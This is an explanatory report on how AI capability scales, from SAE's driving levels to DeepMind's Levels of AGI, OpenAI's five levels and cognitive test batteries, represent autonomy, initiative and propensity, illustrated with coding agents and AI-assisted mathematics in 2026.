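# How measures of AI capability should represent autonomy and initiative

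## What competence, autonomy and initiative mean

Measures of AI capability are the tests, scores and level schemes that researchers, companies and governments use to describe how far artificial intelligence has come. Most readers take them to show how good a system is at its tasks, but it has become harder to ignore how much a system does without a person. A language model can write an excellent contract on request and do nothing between requests, while a weaker model inside the right software can run for days unsupervised. People who design scales have handled this difference in several ways. Some put independence and skill on the same scale, some measure only skill, some use the length of the tasks a system can finish as a stand-in for independence, and a few give independence its own scale.

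Whether any of these choices makes sense depends on what the words mean, and writers on AI often use "autonomy", "agency" and "initiative" interchangeably.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed at the end of training, that a computer uses to turn one text into another. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email, and it does nothing between inputs. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold first sends the model a text describing the task and the available tools. If the model's reply contains a request, such as to run a program, the scaffold runs the program, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no request or when it reaches a limit on time or money.

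Developers usually call a model in such a loop an AI agent, but the term has no settled meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's focuses on who does the work, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's focuses on who controls the steps, describing systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an agent.

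Bent (2025) proposes a stricter definition in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Under this definition, an agent must change its surroundings in a lasting and observable way, pursue objectives through multi-step planning, and keep some representation of its surroundings between interactions. A basic chatbot fails the first requirement. But the objectives may come from outside the system, so it can meet all three requirements without choosing what to work on.

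### The core terms

Task competence is how well a system performs a task that someone gives it. Autonomy is how far it operates without human involvement. Initiative is starting an action or choosing a goal that nobody requested. A system can have autonomy or initiative with little or none of the other. A coding agent that works unattended overnight on an assigned bug has considerable autonomy but shows no initiative. A calendar program that suggests leaving early because of traffic, then waits for an answer, shows a little initiative but has almost no autonomy.

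Agency is the capacity to form an aim and act on it. Several authors use the word to mean autonomy, but Feng and colleagues distinguish the two. Bent avoids "agency" because the word is loaded in philosophy and sociology, and instead measures "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the features people associate with agents.

A system's independence depends partly on what people let it do, so permission needs separate treatment. Permitted autonomy is the independence a developer, user or organisation allows, and exercised autonomy is the independence observed in actual use. If a user grants an agent full freedom but stops it every few minutes to check, permitted autonomy is high and exercised autonomy is low. Bent reports two related terms from Whitt, a policy writer. "Agenticity" is how well a system achieves complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" is how much authority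 it actually has to represent its user.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do when pushed. A model may be able to spot a suspicious payment and report it unasked, yet almost never do so. An ordinary competence test will not reveal this, because the model is asked to do the task. The gap between what an agent can do and what it tends to do also affects users. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to type a prompt at all, because they could not tell how extensively the agent would act on it.

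### One model in four settings

Suppose a small company maintains a piece of software and uses the same language model throughout, with the same parameters.

In the first setting, a developer pastes an error message into a chat window and asks for the cause. The model answers. The developer decides whether to believe the answer, edits the code and runs it.

In the second, the developer uses the model through a coding tool that can read and edit the project, and the model now proposes every step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has "permission modes" that determine whether it asks before acting. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page of the tool's documentation, the default mode lets Claude read files without asking but requires the developer's approval for any edit or command that changes something.

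In the third setting, the developer assigns a goal, such as "make the failing tests pass", and leaves. Claude Code has two modes that suit this. In auto mode, a second model approves or denies each action in the developer's place. In the mode that bypasses permissions, all tools run without prompts, and the documentation recommends it only for isolated machines. The permission mode controls whether the tool asks for approval, while a separate sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs.

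The model and its tools are the same in the second setting and the third. Claude Code users can switch among several modes mid-session by pressing two keys. Anthropic can also raise permitted autonomy for many users at once, without a new model, by changing the default mode, as it did in 2026. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, while enterprise customers would still have to opt in for the time being.

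The fourth setting adds a timer. OpenClaw is software that connects a model to a user's tools and messaging accounts. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and sends it a fixed text as a scheduled user message. The text tells the agent to follow a checklist if there is one, not to infer old tasks from earlier conversations, and to stay silent if nothing needs attention. In OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a newer page, the timer has become an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which the user can edit, switch off or permanently delete.

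| Setting | What starts the work | Source of the goal | Human involvement during the work | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | The user's message | The user | The user carries out every action | None |
| Works with approval | The user's message | The user | The user clears each change | None |
| Works unattended | The user's message | The user | None, unless something blocks the agent | None required |
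| Wakes on a timer | A clock | A standing brief, which the model interprets | None until the agent reports | Possible, within the brief |

The model's competence stays fixed across these settings in the sense that its parameters do not change, but its measured performance might. A model that can run the tests and check for failures will probably repair more bugs than the same model in a chat window, and a developer who approves each step may catch mistakes that would go uncorrected if the model ran unattended overnight. A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold and supervision. The second and third settings give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the permission given to the model.

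An agent woken by a timer does not seem to show initiative by waking, since the wake-up call reaches the model as a user message like any other. Its next action may show initiative, depending on the prompt. Suppose the agent finds that a security certificate is about to expire and warns the owner. If the checklist mentions certificates, somebody requested the warning. If the checklist is empty or mentions only "anything urgent", nobody requested that particular action, and the agent showed some initiative within a broad brief. An observer who sees only the warning cannot tell which of these happened. Silence is even harder to interpret, because the agent may have found nothing, missed something, or noticed something and followed the instruction to stay quiet. The observer would need to know the prompt to begin to draw a conclusion about the model's propensity.

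### Autonomy and pro-activeness in earlier research

Computer scientists separated these properties decades before language models. When Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed the field in *Intelligent agents*, researchers already disagreed about what an agent was, and the two worried that the word might become a "noise" term. They offered a "weak notion" of agency with four properties. Autonomy means operating without direct intervention by humans or others, with some control over one's actions and internal state. Social ability means communicating with other agents. Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding in time. Pro-activeness means going beyond responding to pursue goals by "taking the initiative".

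One of their imagined scenarios shows why the list needs both autonomy and pro-activeness. A researcher's digital assistant is notified that a conference has accepted the researcher's paper. Without being asked, it searches databases for travel options and presents the cheapest and most convenient ones, but it leaves the choice to the researcher. A later survey, *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, describes a program with autonomy but no initiative, which watches for incoming email and displays an icon. The program runs without anyone's help, and the survey accepts it as autonomous. But the survey doesn't count it as an agent, because it lacks flexible behaviour, including the ability to take the initiative where appropriate.

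Pro-activeness in this sense still combines goal-directedness with initiative. The coding agent that works overnight on assigned tests is goal-directed but takes no initiative as defined above, because the developer set the goal.

Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion of agency, in which researchers characterise a system by its beliefs, intentions and obligations. They recognised that such descriptions are easy to give, and cite Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes its user wants it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because anyone who knows how a switch works has a simpler one. In their view, describing a system by its beliefs and aims becomes useful when the system is too complex for a practical mechanical explanation. Agency in this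 sense therefore depends partly on what other explanations the observer has, which is one reason to be careful about giving it a number.

For autonomy, Wooldridge and Jennings refer to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is a relation. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) defined the relation as X being autonomous from Y, in a context C, with respect to a goal. For example, an agent may be independent of its user but dependent on a website, or able to edit code independently but not to publish it. Castelfranchi (1995) also distinguished executive autonomy, which concerns the means to a goal, from motivational autonomy. A delivery drone that receives a destination and picks its own route has executive autonomy. Motivational autonomy, which Castelfranchi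 regards as the complete form, requires that the agent have goals of its own.

According to the same work, designers can build goals into an agent, or the agent can learn them, adopt them from others through orders or requests, or discover them by reasoning about how to reach some further end. This last source complicates any simple test of initiative. An agent told to make a program's tests pass may conclude that it must first upgrade a library. Nobody requested the upgrade, but it serves a requested goal, so it falls under executive autonomy. Redesigning the project's website would go beyond the assignment. Many cases fall between these two, such as repairing an unrelated fault along the way, and whether they count as part of the assignment depends on how broadly one reads the original request.

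### The six levels of driving automation

Many scales of AI autonomy take their form from the automobile industry. SAE International, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. The levels divide driving into steering and speed control, watching the road and responding to events, and the fallback, or what happens when the system fails or reaches its limits. They also record whether the system works only under particular conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather.

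| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
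| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The table doesn't describe how well the car drives. SAE International calls the levels nominal, not ordinal, meaning the numbers are names and a Level 4 feature is not "better" than a Level 3 one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have run for decades, count as Level 4 because no passenger has to take over. A Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer.

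That oddity arises because the scheme combines two independent axes, the division of roles and the conditions of operation, into one for simplicity, as SAE International acknowledges. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore has to state the conditions as well as the level.

Manufacturers assign the levels based on what the designers intend, and no set of tests can conclusively verify them. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Similarly, a user who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still classified as the person ready to take over. In the vocabulary used here, J3016 comes closer to recording permitted autonomy than exercised autonomy. The level also applies to the feature that is switched on, not to the car, so one car can offer Level 2 assistance on the highway and Level 4 parking, much as one model can work under several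 permission modes.

SAE International's levels of driving automation do not measure initiative. Its definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel, so even a Level 5 car needs someone to make both decisions. The standard avoids the word "autonomous" partly because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves. Most designers of AI scales who borrowed the numbered levels use the word anyway.

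## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced one of the schemes that followed the car industry in using numbered levels. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", presents skill and autonomy in separate tables. A later version (2024) appeared in the proceedings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

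Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Researchers disagree about the details. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and related ideas, from Alan Turing's imitation game to an argument that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. A system need not think like a human or be conscious to count as AGI.
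2. Measure both generality and performance. A model that attempts every kind of task but often gets the answer wrong does not qualify.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.
4. Count potential, not deployment. A system that demonstrates the required abilities qualifies even if nobody puts it to use.
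5. Test systems on realistic tasks that people value, even if those tasks are harder to score automatically.
6. Define a series of levels instead of a single finish line.

### The grid of performance and generality

Performance here means how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality means the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

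| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None |
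| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it may do much better on some of them. The grid does not cover who starts the work or who supervises it. A system that answered every question better than any human but did nothing between questions would be in the bottom right cell, which the authors call artificial superintelligence.

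Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark or specify which tasks should count and how many a system must pass. They wrote that passing the majority of a suitable benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share would probably be very high, though short of 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks at the Competent standard could be Competent AGI if a majority is enough, or Emerging AGI if the required share is very high.

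The generality axis is also coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies agents by several properties, including generality. Lassiter and Bent report that it criticises the grid for offering only "narrow" and "general", and that it proposes five degrees of generality based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered.

### Why autonomy is not part of the definition

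Some earlier definitions of AGI included autonomy. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early book on AGI required "autonomous self-control". Morris and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition for neglecting abilities without a clear economic value and for implying that a system must be deployed. They don't object to "highly autonomous", but they leave it out of their own definition.

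"Levels of AGI" argues that a system's abilities make certain harms possible, but that the likelihood of those harms also depends on the interface, task, setting and user, all of which people choose. Developers could build an AGI and decide not to let it operate autonomously, or give it more freedom in some circumstances than in others. If autonomy were part of the definition, the same model could be AGI in one product and not in another.

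Levels of AGI uses cars as an analogy to show that a system's abilities do not determine how much it should do on its own. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation to teach someone to drive, take a driving test, enjoy driving, or cope with weather in which the sensors fail.

The separation is incomplete, however, because knowing when to ask for help counts towards a system's generality under the third principle and is also one of the main things a person would want to check before letting the system work unsupervised.

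### The autonomy table and "unlocking"

The second table describes six ways of dividing work between a person and an AI system. For each, it gives the level of capability at which the authors expected the arrangement to become likely, and examples of the risks it introduces.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely with | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable | Those that exist already |
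| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Reading a sign with a translation app | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
| 2, Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising documents with a language model | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided relationships with AI, rapid social change |
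| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (none in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

*Levels of AGI* makes one central claim about its two tables, which is that increasing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A level of capability unlocks a level of autonomy when people could successfully deploy and adopt a system with that much autonomy. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy makes sense, and people choose a level within that limit. For some levels of autonomy, the paper also gives a lower capability at which that level is merely possible. For example, collaboration is possible with Emerging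 AGI and likely with Competent AGI.

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to unlock the same autonomy level. "Levels of AGI" attributes this to the uneven performance of general systems. A model that is Emerging overall may be Competent or Expert at some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those.

Claude Code's permission modes already confirm that capability does not dictate autonomy. But the idea that each row needs a particular level of capability is still a prediction, as "Levels of AGI" acknowledges. The paper adds that Levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the system also has certain metacognitive and social abilities, such as understanding what other people know and want.

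### Placing ChatGPT and Claude

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and other leading language models in the grid as Emerging AGI overall, because they judged the models to be Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and questions of fact.

ChatGPT has one place in the grid, but it fits at least three levels of the autonomy table, depending on how a person uses it. Someone who asks it to summarise documents is using it as a consultant. Asking it to correct grammar resembles one of the table's examples of a tool, and chatting with it as a fictional character resembles one of the examples of a collaborator.

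*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, equates human-level AGI with Competent AGI and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". It does not rate particular models, but by its account Claude running in Claude Code would share a cell with the ChatGPT of 2023. This is odd, because the report's list of recent achievements by AI systems includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and no unskilled person could do either.

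Whether Claude has reached Competent AGI depends on which tasks a rater includes. The case for Competent or higher is strong if the tasks are mostly professional work with text and code. The case is weaker if they also include learning and retaining new skills, because Claude's parameters stay fixed while people use it, although a scaffold can save notes for later sessions.

Claude's place on the autonomy table is also unclear. When a developer approves every edit, Claude is a consultant, or perhaps a collaborator. If the developer instead assigns a bug and leaves Claude to work overnight, Claude does substantial work only because a person called on it, which fits the definition of a consultant (Level 2). But nobody takes part while it works, which suggests an agent (Level 5).

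These readings are three levels apart because "Levels of AGI" changes its criterion between rows. It defines a consultant partly by who starts the work, which is a matter of initiative, and an agent by the absence of human involvement, which is a matter of autonomy. It also assumes that a Level 5 agent acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. To check this, a rater would need evidence about Claude's behaviour, which the permission mode doesn't provide.

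### Objections to the autonomy table

The placements suggest that the autonomy table describes how people choose to use a system, not what the system does by itself. Morris and colleagues would largely accept this. They characterise autonomy by the style of interaction between people and AI, and contrast their table with older taxonomies based on how much control a designer gives up to the computer.

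In this report's vocabulary, the table is closest to a record of permitted autonomy. Suppose two companies each give an assistant full freedom to act. One assistant finds and repairs a fault that nobody reported, and the other does nothing for a week. A rater who goes by the freedom each assistant is given would put both at Level 5, despite the large difference in initiative.

Some of the examples do not fit the division of work either. Protein folding illustrates Level 4, where the AI is supposed to lead. But AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from an amino acid sequence that a scientist supplies, and it doesn't choose the protein or decide what to do with the answer. Judged by the division of work, it is a tool or a consultant. It seems to be placed at Level 4 because it performs well, which the other table was meant to record.

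Another objection is that autonomy does not depend closely on capability, since a very simple system can run unattended. The email-watching program described earlier needs no supervision and hardly any skill. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, accounts for such cases by scoring autonomy separately from other properties. The scale's bottom level, for fixed automation that follows a script, requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95, while the next level, for language-model agents, requires only 0.5. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly argue that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability.

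Morris and colleagues have a partial answer to the example of the script, because "unlocking" refers to successful use. A script can run alone because its job is small and predictable, whereas a personal assistant has to handle requests that its designers never anticipated. The script is not a counterexample if the table is read as a forecast of when people can safely hand over broad responsibilities. The table is less convincing as a general scale of autonomy, because it has no obvious place for a system that is simple and unsupervised.

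People can evidently deploy something like a Level 5 assistant before it is reliable enough to count as unlocked. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access, and found ten vulnerabilities in two weeks.

The best defence of the table is that risk depends on the chosen mode of interaction. A model has the same capability level whether it summarises a company's accounts in a chat window or has authority to make payments, but in the second case a mistake could empty a bank account before anyone noticed. A risk assessor needs to know which arrangement the company has chosen, and the grid alone does not show this. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) supports the general point, concluding from an analysis of different levels of agent that risks to people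 increase as users give up more control.

This defence justifies recording how people use a system, but it doesn't make that record sufficient. Two models with the same payment authority may differ in how readily they make a payment that nobody requested. Neither the capability level nor the autonomy level captures this difference in propensity.

### Changes since 2023

The revised paper renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but keeps the same threshold. Morris (2024) still used the old name in *Levels of AGI*, a summary of the paper. The revised paper credits the new name to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, use the level to set the scope of their safety plan, which covers systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

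In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) address uneven performance across tasks, or "jaggedness". They describe a level of AGI as a minimum of general capability, which a system may far exceed in some skills. They propose publishing a profile of scores across tasks alongside the level. To compare a model with people, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

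They work through two tasks, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. The percentiles below follow from their figures if human scores are normally distributed.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 against a human average of 6.24; about the 98th percentile | 41% against a human average of 64.2%; about the 15th percentile |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25; just under the 99th percentile | 75%; about the 68th percentile |

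If these two tasks were the whole benchmark, the floor would have risen from below Competent to Competent in one generation of models, almost entirely because of the puzzles. The result also depends heavily on the comparison group. The mathematics scores come from expert competitors, while the puzzle scores come from people without particular expertise, and it is unclear who would count as a "skilled adult" at visual puzzles. The paper presents the numbers only as an illustration and states that it is not official Google DeepMind policy.

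They also suggest that a very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan across several fields, and so continue to depend on people to fill the gaps. If they are right, a system's weakest relevant skill may limit its autonomy more than its average skill does.

Other Google DeepMind researchers have built on the levels. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework tests ten cognitive faculties, call the levels a first step. Genewein and colleagues raise the threshold for superintelligence from outperforming every individual to outperforming large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of people working on one problem for ten years.

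These revisions all concern capability. The six autonomy levels have the same definitions in Morris's 2024 summary and in the revised paper, which still lists autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

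## OpenAI's five levels and the cognitive test batteries

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI has a separate table for autonomy. OpenAI's five levels instead put reasoning and acting on one scale, so a system appears to become more capable by becoming an agent. Cognitive test batteries score abilities such as memory and reasoning, but not how independently a system works.

### From chatbots to organizations

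In July 2024, OpenAI told its employees about a five-level system for tracking its progress towards AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, gives the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
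| 3 | Agents | Take actions |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an entire organisation |

OpenAI executives reportedly placed the company at Level 1, close to Level 2. The list does not mention AGI, but The Decoder, a technology news site, equates Level 5 with AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. The charter's definition includes autonomy, but the list has no separate measure of it. Level 3 is the first level at which systems take actions, and from there upwards a single number represents both a system's independence and its skill.

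This makes it hard to assign a particular model to a level. When the developer in the earlier example pastes an error message into a chat window, the model is at most a reasoner. If the developer then puts it in a scaffold that can edit files and run tests, it moves up a level to agent, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Even the top level of OpenAI's scale leaves out initiative. Presgraves (2026) argues in *The Autonomous Agency Scale* that a system could take over whole functions of an organisation and still act only when prompted. For example, an AI system might settle every claim an insurance company received but never notice that one type of policy was losing money. It would be doing the work of a claims department without running the company.

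### Are these stages or applications?

A more basic objection is that the five levels are different uses of AI and need not arrive in any particular order. Most restaurants and removal firms employ nobody with a doctorate, so software that ran one might not need to be a reasoner in OpenAI's sense. Many people act reliably on someone else's behalf without being able to solve doctoral-level problems. A mathematician can prove an important theorem while doing nothing in the outside world except writing it down, which suggests that an innovator need not be much of an agent.

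The ladder is easier to defend as a forecast of the order in which OpenAI would build these systems, and that forecast has done well. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) mentions OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model previewed in late 2024, and a group of agents that companies released in 2025. In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics.

But the order of arrival is weak evidence that one level depends on another, since developers may just have worked on them in that order. Specialised systems did not follow that order. The OECD's example of a creative AI system is AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that found surprising strategies by playing games against itself, years before ChatGPT could hold a conversation.

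### Who directed the mathematics of 2026?

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes six months of rapid progress. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a question about points and distances that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

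By this point AI had clearly reached Level 4. The discoveries varied widely in how much independence they required, which is what matters for OpenAI's scale.

The October results involved little human direction. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's model solved 63% of those problems completely and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it completely solved roughly 6% of them. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

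The model therefore had considerable autonomy but showed no initiative in choosing its problems. In Castelfranchi's terms, it had executive autonomy, because it worked out for itself how to reach a goal that OpenAI supplied.

It is harder to judge how much help the prompts contained, because OpenAI published them for only ten of the results, and a single prompt might state a problem in one line or suggest a whole strategy. One of the most important results, which ruled out a large part of the region where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could have been, was an exception to the usual procedure. Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more than three hours of computing.

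Alpöge directed Claude much more closely. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and then guided the work to a situation where the same ideas might apply. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He thought one of its suggestions, about the length of a chain of mathematical constructions, would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The finished proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

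Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasises the human share. He writes that Alpöge guided the work over a period of months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's own timeline is shorter, running from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the completed proof on November 16. Alpöge set the direction on either account, but the success of the collaboration doesn't show whether Claude needed him. Even the people involved can disagree about the human share. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, recounts how the Navier-Stokes announcement set off a heated dispute about how much mathematicians and AI had each contributed.

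These results support the objection that innovation and independence are different, since a model that worked alone on an assigned problem and a model that followed a mathematician's plan both reached Level 4. They do not refute the order of OpenAI's levels, because the systems that produced them could also work as agents. Even Claude probably worked without supervision for long stretches, since nobody could have approved 17 million lines one at a time.

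Goldman describes Level 4 as systems that aid in invention, which Claude did for Alpöge. The Decoder describes it as systems that make inventions themselves, which fits the October results better. OpenAI's levels would need a separate measure of human involvement to distinguish aiding an invention from making one.

Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to innovate without initiative. Mathematicians have spent centuries collecting open problems and arguing about which are important, so OpenAI could give its model thousands of good questions at once. In a business or a biology laboratory, finding a question worth asking is often much of the work. Marcus adds that a computer can check a proof, and that few other fields have a similar check. Automatic checking makes it safer to leave a system alone, because a wrong answer is less likely to go unnoticed. A model that can work unattended on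 a theorem may still need close supervision when it plans a clinical trial.

### What the cognitive batteries score

Cognitive test batteries avoid the question of order by describing a system's abilities separately, much as psychologists do with people. Burnell and colleagues propose one such battery, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents another. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has produced a set of AI Capability Indicators.

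| | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | Ten cognitive faculties | Ten cognitive domains | Nine capabilities, from language to robotics |
| Human comparison | A broad sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education | A well-educated adult | Full human ability, at Level 5 |
| How scores combine | A percentile for each faculty, with no total | Up to 10% for each domain, added together | A level from 1 to 5 for each capability, with no total |
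| Planning | One of the executive functions | One of five abilities under reasoning | Part of problem solving |
| Self-monitoring | Part of metacognition | No separate ability | Part of metacognition and critical thinking |
| Independence | No score | No score | No separate scale |

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). People and AI systems would take the same tests under the same conditions, and a system's score for a faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed. So far the framework has only hypothetical profiles of systems' scores, because good tests are scarce for several of the faculties, including metacognition and attention. Google DeepMind launched a hackathon in March 2026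 to build more tests.

Many of the abilities in this framework would help a system work alone. They include planning, noticing one's own errors, and prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment. The framework also includes attention to unexpected changes that call for a response, which an agent would need to spot an expiring security certificate that nobody had mentioned.

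The list includes "goal setting", but testing this ability does not test initiative, because an examiner starts the work. A system that sets sensible goals when asked may still not set any unprompted. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that what a system tends to do will strongly affect how safe and reliable it is, but they leave these propensities out of their framework. They also warn that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system in the job it will do.

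Hendrycks and colleagues base their battery on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. They add the ten domain scores into a single "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new information in long-term memory.

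Adding the scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a complete failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. The system still earns nine points for speed, although Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent.

This weakness also matters for autonomy, because an agent that forgets what it learned the day before needs a person to remind it or a scaffold that keeps notes. It can lower the AGI Score by at most ten points, the same as being slow. Multiplying the domain scores would give the weakness too much weight, since GPT-5's single zero would make its total zero. A profile avoids both problems by keeping the scores separate.

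Planning has little influence on the AGI Score because it is one of five abilities that share a single domain's 10%. The battery's closest test of independent behaviour checks whether a system remembers a user's rules and preferences and applies them "unprompted" later. This tests memory, since the user has already stated the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

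The OECD's experts rated the best AI systems of November 2024 on nine scales. They gave Level 3 to language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory, and Level 2 to the other five capabilities. To earn a level, a system must show most of the abilities in its description consistently and reliably. The Level 2 rating for problem solving is now badly out of date, since it predates the mathematical results of 2026.

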